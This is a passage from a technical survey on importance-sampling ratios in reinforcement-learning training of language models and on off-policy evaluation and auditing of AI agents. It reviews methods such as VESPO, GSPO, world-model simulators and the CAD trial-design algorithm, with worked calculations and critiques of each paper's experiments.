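VESPO's advantage is largest on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. The generating and training programs can choose different subnetworks for the same token, which widens the gap between their probabilities. As the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 64, VESPO's accuracy fell from 70.0 to 61.8, while GSPO's fell from 59.9 to 47.6. When Shen and colleagues normalised VESPO's product by length, training collapsed after about 350 steps. These results show that the treatment of the full product matters when the answers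 are old, but not whether VESPO benefits from the weights themselves or from leaving out answers whose probability has changed a lot. Testing a version that kept the same answers but weighted them equally would separate the two effects.

Shen et al. and Li et al. both chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the same benchmarks they report. This raises all the scores and favours methods whose results fluctuate more during training.

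### Training without the ratio

In these methods, the ratio weights the gradient and determines when clipping applies. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed one of these roles at a time in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, with two updates per batch. Setting the weight to 1 while keeping the clipping had almost no effect on stability, but training became unstable when they kept the weight and removed the clipping.

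Removing the weight was also harmless in the variants DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO. Removing the clipping did not destabilise Dr. GRPO within 300 steps, so clipping is not always necessary either.

With only one update per batch, the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1 and clipping never applies. GRPO eventually collapsed in this setting, even though its gradient needed no correction. Zhang, Kim and colleagues therefore replaced the ratio with a rule that skips any answer whose average token probability under the current model is above about 0.86, and training stayed stable. With several updates per batch, the new method matched GRPO on mathematics benchmarks, averaging 26.0 against GRPO's 25.5 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.0 against 33.0 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. An epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, because the program no longer had to recompute the old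 policy's probabilities.

The main experiments used at most four updates per batch and models of up to 3 billion parameters. Under these conditions the per-token ratios are close to 1, so setting them to exactly 1 unsurprisingly changes little. Zhang, Kim and colleagues expect their method to perform worse when the policies differ more, although it was still stable with 16 updates per batch.

### Using the same ratios to estimate a value

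Approximations that work in training can fail in evaluation. If an analyst weighted logged rewards by GSPO's ratio, nearly all the weights on long answers would be close to 1, so the estimate would be close to the old model's average reward however good the new model was. Per-decision weighting does not help, because the only reward comes after the last token and must be weighted by the full product of ratios.

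The divergence is also larger when the two policies are different models. With a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 per token, the mean square of the product of ratios is about $10^{41}$ after 1,000 tokens.

For single answers, the analyst can usually generate the new model's answers and lacks only human ratings of them. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses an automated judge to rate the new answers, then corrects the average rating based on the judge's errors on older answers that people have rated. It weights each older answer by how close it is to the new ones in a numerical representation of meaning, so it needs no token probabilities. The estimate is biased if the judge makes different errors on answers that are close in this representation. In a simulation with little overlap, the usual ratios were almost all near zero, so the correction weighted by them vanished and left the judge's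 uncorrected average. The paper also reports better results than the baselines on real language-model tasks.

### Dropping past weights: the chess puzzles

A recommender faces the same problem when it makes many decisions for one person. Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to choose puzzles for players on Chess.com, using 1.5 billion attempts by 3.1 million users. The site's policy picks at random from puzzles near the player's rating, so its probabilities are available. Nie and colleagues judged products of ratios over 256 puzzles impractical because of their variance. Instead, they used sequences of 32 puzzles, weighted each reward only by the ratio for its own step, and clipped each ratio to between 0.1 and 10.

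| Player's rating | Site's policy | New policy, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1,000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1,000–1,500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1,500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

Without the past weights, the estimate measures what would happen if the new policy chose one puzzle for a player whose earlier puzzles all came from the old policy. It leaves out what the player would have learned from the new policy's earlier choices, which is the effect a teaching policy is supposed to have. Clipping adds a bias, which can be upward or downward because clipping lowers the large ratios and raises the small ones.

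The figure for the weakest players, 57.4, also looks too high to be possible. A fully solved puzzle earns $e^{0.002d}$, where $d$ is the puzzle's rating minus the player's. The site offers puzzles at most 200 points above the player, so the largest possible reward in the log is $e^{0.4} = 1.49$. If the returns are sums over 32 puzzles, a perfect player would earn at most 47.7. An estimate of 57.4 therefore requires weights that average at least 1.2, while correct weights average 1. Raising small ratios to 0.1 can add at most 0.1 to that average, so there must be another error. Perhaps the site did not always follow its stated rule.

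Nie and colleagues did not test the policy on players. A language model imitating expert ratings rated the policy's puzzles slightly more enjoyable and slightly harder, but these ratings do not measure learning. They say direct human evaluation is still needed.

### Replaying an agent's logs

Language-model agents also interact with an environment. An agent reads a web page or a program's output, writes an action, and receives a new observation that depends on that action. Each action is many tokens long.

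The simplest approach ignores the ratios and assumes that the old log still applies when the model changes. Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption in *The Replay Gap*, using Qwen3 models of 4 and 14 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. She stopped runs partway through, rebuilt the environment and let the other model continue. After an early switch, the new run matched the old log for only 3 to 8 per cent of the remaining steps. Part of the difference was noise, since the smaller model matched its own log for only 27 per cent of the steps when it continued its own run.

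Gonuguntla then used the second model's logged run on the same problem to predict the result of each switch. The predictions were 97 to 100 per cent accurate, but only because nearly every run failed. They missed all three successes and predicted two that did not happen, so always predicting failure would have made three errors instead of five. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but the predictions were checked against real runs. Gonuguntla also argues that a product of ratios over 50 steps would leave almost no effective sample, but did not test importance sampling.

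### Replacing ratios with a world model

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the logarithm of the trajectory ratio reached between 18 and 35 in absolute value on four agent benchmarks. A logarithm of 35 means a ratio of about $10^{15}$. Liu, Xiong and colleagues instead learn a simulator of the environment from the logs. The new agent acts in the simulator, which produces the next observation and a predicted reward at each step, and the average total reward is the estimate. This removes the variance of the ratios but introduces model error. A wrong observation can lead the agent to a different action, and the errors can accumulate over the run. The paper gives no bound on the resulting error.

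Liu, Xiong and colleagues compared the estimates with real runs by rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the policies in the right order and −1 when they reverse it. Across six comparisons, the average correlation was 0.82 for the world model, 0.48 for self-normalised importance sampling, 0.10 for fitted Q-evaluation and −0.61 for ordinary importance sampling. Self-normalised importance sampling did at least as well as the world model in three of the six, which they attribute to numerical rounding.

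The test was easier than comparing new agents would be. Five of the six comparisons each ranked only five versions of one agent that took a random action 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time. Ranking the versions by how rarely they acted at random would probably have worked well too. With five points the correlations are also imprecise, and one 95 per cent interval runs from −0.91 to 1. The sixth comparison pooled ten versions of two agents and gave a correlation of 0.81, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.

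A correct ranking does not show how often an agent will succeed, so these results cannot support a lower bound on its value. The simulator also has little data to learn from in situations where the logged agent never took the new agent's actions. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) points out that more logs from the same policy do not supply the missing data.

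## Auditing an agent with logs and a few targeted trials

The importance-sampling ratio is undefined for an action the behaviour policy never takes, and more logs from that policy will not contain the action.

### Two worlds with the same logs

Suppose an agent has two tools. The old version always uses the first, which succeeds half the time. The new version would use the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. In one world the second tool always succeeds, and in another it always fails. Both worlds produce the same logs, since the old version never uses the second tool. But the new version's success rate is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$ in the first world and $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ in the second.

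The usual estimators still return a number. Ordinary importance sampling gives every record a weight of 0.8, so its estimate averages 0.4 in both worlds. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that its expected estimate is too low by exactly the expected reward from the missing actions. In effect, it counts the second tool's reward as zero. Self-normalised importance sampling gives 0.5, as if the second tool worked as well as the first. An average weight of 0.8 instead of 1 is one warning sign, and the shortfall of 0.2 is the probability that the target policy takes a missing action.

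The gap widens over several decisions. In a run of ten, the new version would avoid the second tool throughout with probability $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7 per cent, so the logs contain no runs like the other 89 per cent. The ratio fails to exist only for that 89 per cent, because the two trajectory distributions share the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that a single gap of this kind makes the distributions mutually singular, meaning that they have no trajectories in common.

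Comparing two policies can be easier than estimating the value of either one. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026) points out that if both policies would use a missing tool equally often in the same situations, its unknown reward cancels from the difference between their values. In experiments with simulated workplace tools, a fallback that preserved the baseline's choices made the difference identifiable in all five runs with missing tools, but conservative confidence bounds did not establish an improvement. The cancellation does not help when the baseline is the policy that produced the logs, because that policy never uses the missing tool.

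*From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) describes the two ways to handle actions missing from the logs. One is to make an assumption that links them to the logged actions, and the other is to run new interventions that take them.

### Bounds that admit the gap

The weakest useful assumption is that the reward lies within a known range. If success rates lie between 0 and 1, the new version's value lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Economists call limits of this kind Manski bounds. Their width is the target policy's probability of taking an action missing from the logs, multiplied by the range of the reward.

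Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, narrow these bounds for single decisions by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. They split the value into a part that the logs identify, which importance sampling can estimate, and a part from contexts where the behaviour policy never takes the action. Let $m(x)$ be the action's mean reward in context $x$. The assumption is that $m$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between contexts. Every logged context $x_j$ in which the behaviour policy could take the action then limits the mean reward at an unseen context $x$:

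$$\max_j \left[m(x_j) - L\,d(x,x_j)\right] \;\le\; m(x) \;\le\; \min_j \left[m(x_j) + L\,d(x,x_j)\right].$$

The analyst replaces $m(x_j)$ with a fitted value and averages the limits over the unseen contexts. As the log grows, the resulting interval converges to the narrowest one that the assumption allows.

For example, suppose patients have severity scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. Doctors have given a drug only to patients with scores below 0.5, and the target policy would extend it to patients with scores up to 0.7. This adds a fifth of all patients, at an average distance of 0.1 from the old cutoff. If 60 per cent of treated patients recover at a score of 0.5 and $L = 1$, the new group's recovery rate is between 50 and 70 per cent, so it contributes between 0.10 and 0.14 to the overall recovery rate. Manski bounds put that contribution between 0 and 0.20. The width of the interval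 is at most $2L$ times the average distance times the target policy's probability of a missing action.

The steepest change in outcomes among the logged contexts gives only a minimum for $L$, because outcomes may change faster outside those contexts. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend working backwards from the decision. In the example, if the policy is worth deploying only when the new group contributes at least 0.11, it passes for any $L$ up to 0.5, and a clinician can judge whether an $L$ in that range is plausible.

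If $L$ is too small, the interval can miss the true value. Khan and colleagues tested the method on a standard classification dataset, with a reward of 1 for choosing the correct label. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 records, an interval existed in 78.5 per cent of samples but contained the true value, to within 0.01, in only 40.8 per cent of samples, so about half of the intervals were wrong. With 3,000 records, the assumption contradicted the fitted rewards in every sample, which showed that $L$ was too small and left no interval to report. With $L = 5$ and 10,000 records, coverage was 98.4 per cent.

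They also used click records from Yahoo's front page. At $L = 1$, the intervals were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than Manski bounds, with the largest reduction where the fewest records lacked overlap. Manski bounds are easy to improve on here because they allow for the possibility that every unseen visitor clicks, whereas Khan and colleagues give a click rate of 4.5 per cent as an example of a deployment target.

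*Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to the Q-function for sequences of decisions. If the Q-function changes by at most $\eta$ per unit of distance, and every possible state-action pair is within $\varepsilon$ of a logged one, the interval's width is at most $2\eta\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\eta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this limit is 2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The method also assumes that rewards and transitions are deterministic. Chen and colleagues list finding the narrowest possible bounds for whole trajectories as an open problem.

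### Choosing trials to complement the logs

The alternative is to collect the missing data. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) does this to learn a policy in single-decision problems, using logs for the actions they contain and live exploration for the others. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, October 2026) applies the idea to evaluating a fixed policy over many steps. An auditor with $n_{\text{log}}$ logged trajectories can collect up to $n_{\text{trial}}$ new ones and must decide which policy to run in those trials.

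Let $\theta$ be the trials' share of all the trajectories, $d_b$ the visit frequency in the logs and $x$ the visit frequency in the trials. The combined data then have visit frequency $q = (1-\theta)\,d_b + \theta x$. Li, Bi and Ding measure its mismatch with the target policy by

$$\Psi(q) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{d_\pi(s,a)^2}{q(s,a)} = 1 + \chi^2,$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence of the target policy's visit frequency from the combined one. This is the mean square of the visit-frequency ratio. It equals 1 for a perfect match and is infinite if the data lack a pair that the target policy visits. When the auditor can estimate the ratio accurately enough, the mean squared error of the value estimate is at most a constant times $\Psi(q)/n$, where $n$ is the total number of trajectories.

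The auditor cannot choose $x$ freely, because a trial has to reach a state before it can act there. Let $(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})$ be the pair visited one step earlier. In every state $s$, the visit frequencies must satisfy the flow constraint

$$\sum_a x(s,a) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{\tilde{s},\tilde{a}} P(s \mid \tilde{s},\tilde{a})\, x(\tilde{s},\tilde{a}) \;=\; (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s).$$

This is the flow equation that analysts use to learn visit-frequency ratios. Any non-negative $x$ that satisfies it is the visit frequency of the policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. The design problem is therefore to minimise $\Psi((1-\theta)d_b + \theta x)$ over all such $x$. The objective is convex and the constraints are linear, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

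### A calculation with three pairs

Suppose there is one state with three actions, and the process always returns to that state. The target policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, while the logs contain them with frequencies 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. The mismatch is

$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.70} + \frac{0.3^2}{0.29} + \frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 25.4,$$

nearly all of it from the third action. The table shows the effect of adding 100 trials to 900 logged trajectories.

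| Policy in the trials | Combined frequencies | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | 25.4 |
| All actions equally likely | 0.66, 0.29, 0.04 | 6.3 |
| Target policy | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 | 4.6 |
| Third action only (the optimum) | 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 | 2.7 |

By the measure $\Psi/n$, the best design is equivalent to about 9,400 logged trajectories, or to 370 runs of the target policy without any logs. If the third action had never appeared in the logs (action frequencies of 0.7, 0.3 and 0), the initial mismatch would have been infinite, and the same trials would have reduced it to 2.9.

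The flow constraint has no effect in this example because every action is always available. It would matter if the third pair belonged to a second state that a run could enter only by taking the second action and had to leave at the next step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, at most 47 per cent of any trial policy's discounted visits could then be to that pair.

Li, Bi and Ding prove that the smallest achievable mismatch is between 1 and $1/\theta$. The auditor can always reach the upper limit by running the target policy in the trials. Dividing that limit by $n$ gives $1/n_{\text{trial}}$, the same value as using those trials without the logs, so under the best design the logs never make this measure worse. A perfect match is possible only if the logs do not already contain too much of any pair. It is impossible in the example because logged uses of the first action alone make up 63 per cent of the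 combined data, while the target policy takes that action only 20 per cent of the time.

### Learning the design as the trials proceed

In practice, an auditor knows neither the transition probabilities nor the target policy's visit frequency. The algorithm, called CAD, therefore divides the trials into rounds (three in the experiments). In each round, it estimates the transition probabilities by counting, uses them to estimate the target policy's visit frequency, and solves the design problem. It then runs the resulting policy and adds the new trajectories to the data. If the data contain no example of a pair, the algorithm provisionally treats every next state as equally likely. After the last round, it estimates the visit-frequency ratio from all the data and uses it to weight every observed reward.

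For continuous states, the algorithm groups similar states into cells and simulates the target policy with five fitted models of the environment. The grouping can cause an error that more trials won't remove. If the average reward within a cell differs by 0.01 between the policies that collected the data and the target policy, the estimated value can be wrong by up to 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Another theorem bounds the error while allowing for adaptive trials and reused data, but it gives no practical guarantee at the experiments' settings. The algorithm adds $10^{-6}$ to each weight's denominator to keep the weights finite. With this constant and the 700 trajectories of the largest Gridworld experiment, one term of the bound on the squared error exceeds 100 million, although the true value is about 3.

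### Results in three environments

Gridworld is a map of 15 squares where the agent must go around a wall to reach a goal within 20 steps. The behaviour policy drifts left, away from the goal. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the target policy copies the behaviour policy except that at low altitude it fires a side engine with probability 0.2. The third study uses records of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Its target policy is a learned driver that is penalised for leaving the road or overlapping another object. Each episode lasts at most 80 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

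The table gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated value, averaged over 50 repetitions (30 for LunarLander). All four methods weight rewards by estimated visit-frequency ratios. The random trials mix random actions with the behaviour policy, except in Gridworld, where every action is random.

| Environment | Logs | Trials | Logs only | Random trials | Target-policy trials | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
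| Gridworld | 100 | 5 | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 20 | 2.97 | 2.72 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Gridworld | 100 | 200 | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 20 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| LunarLander | 1,000 | 200 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 10 | 0.038 | 0.036 | 0.031 | 0.025 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 50 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Waymo | 1,000 | 200 | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
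| Waymo | 500 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The Gridworld logs were almost useless by themselves. The true value is 3.02, and the estimate from the logs alone had an error of 2.97, barely better than always answering zero. Per-decision importance sampling did worse, with an error of 3.1 from 100 logged trajectories and 41 from 200. Adding five designed trials to the logs reduced the error from 2.97 to 0.29.

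The advantage over running the target policy was largest when trials were scarce. It had almost vanished at 200 trials in Gridworld and Waymo, and in one Waymo setting the target policy's trials did slightly better. In LunarLander, CAD still had an error of 4.9 after 200 trials, on a true value of about 14. The LunarLander set-up also standardised the state measurements using 20,000 runs of the target policy, which a real auditor would not have.

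None of the comparisons includes the simplest alternative, which is to average the target policy's returns in the trials and ignore the logs. Some results suggest that this might have done well. With 100 target-policy trials in LunarLander, the error rose from 7.0 to 9.1 as the log grew from 1,000 to 5,000 trajectories. In the Waymo study, it rose from 0.016 to 0.021 as the log grew from 500 to 2,000. With exact ratios, extra logs should not raise the error like this, so the likely cause is errors in the estimated weights.

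### What the trials cost and what they assume

The trials take place in the environment that the audit is supposed to protect. A behaviour policy may avoid an action because it is dangerous, and the design favours actions that the policy avoids. In the three-action example, the target policy takes the third action half the time, but the best trials take it every time. If that action were an untested drug dose, trial participants would receive it twice as often as patients under the target policy. The auditor could cap the action's frequency, and the problem would remain convex, but with a cap of one half the mismatch would be 4.6, about the same as for running the target policy. The Waymo trials avoided this danger because they ran in a driving simulator. However, an auditor can run the target policy in a simulator as often as computing time allows, so the trials' limited budget was artificial.

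The method also needs states that recur and contain everything relevant. A language-model agent whose state is its whole history almost never visits the same state twice, so the auditor would have to group histories and justify the grouping. *Revealing After Overwriting* (2026) shows how badly logs can fail when part of the state is hidden. It constructs two processes in which the same target policy has values of 1/4 and 3/4, even though the usual measures of overlap stay bounded at every horizon. With 20 decisions, about 50 billion logged trajectories are too few to distinguish the processes reliably. If returns lie between 0 and 1, averaging the returns from 24 runs of the target policy would identify the right process with 95 per cent confidence.

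CAD assumes that the auditor knows the target policy's action probabilities. *Online Causal Configuration for Networked Systems via Doubly Robust Steady-State Learning* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without them. The logs contain two actions equally often, one earning 1 and the other 0. Overlap is perfect, but the auditor cannot tell from the logs whether the target policy always takes the first action, for a value of 1, or always takes the second, for a value of 0. An auditor who can run an agent without seeing its probabilities can still estimate its value by averaging its returns.

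CAD outputs a single estimate, not a lower confidence bound. Li, Bi and Ding prove a central limit theorem, but it applies only when the trial policies are fixed and the weights are fitted to separate data, so it does not cover their adaptive algorithm. An auditor could reserve some of the budget for plain runs of the target policy. With 200 such runs and returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 per cent lower bound 0.09 below the average return, and the calculation uses no states or weights.

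An accurate average can hide rare harm, as with the earlier drug that poisons only patients who receive it at every decision. The mismatch depends on how often the target policy visits a pair, but not on what happens there. A pair with a frequency of 0.001 under the target policy and 0.0001 in the logs adds only 0.01 to the mismatch, so the design gives little priority to trials there, even if the reward is −1,000 and lowers the average reward per step by 1. Li, Bi and Ding leave the design of trials for the worst outcomes to future work. If a failure occurs once in 1,000 runs, 50 ordinary runs of the target policy have a 95 per cent chance of missing it.
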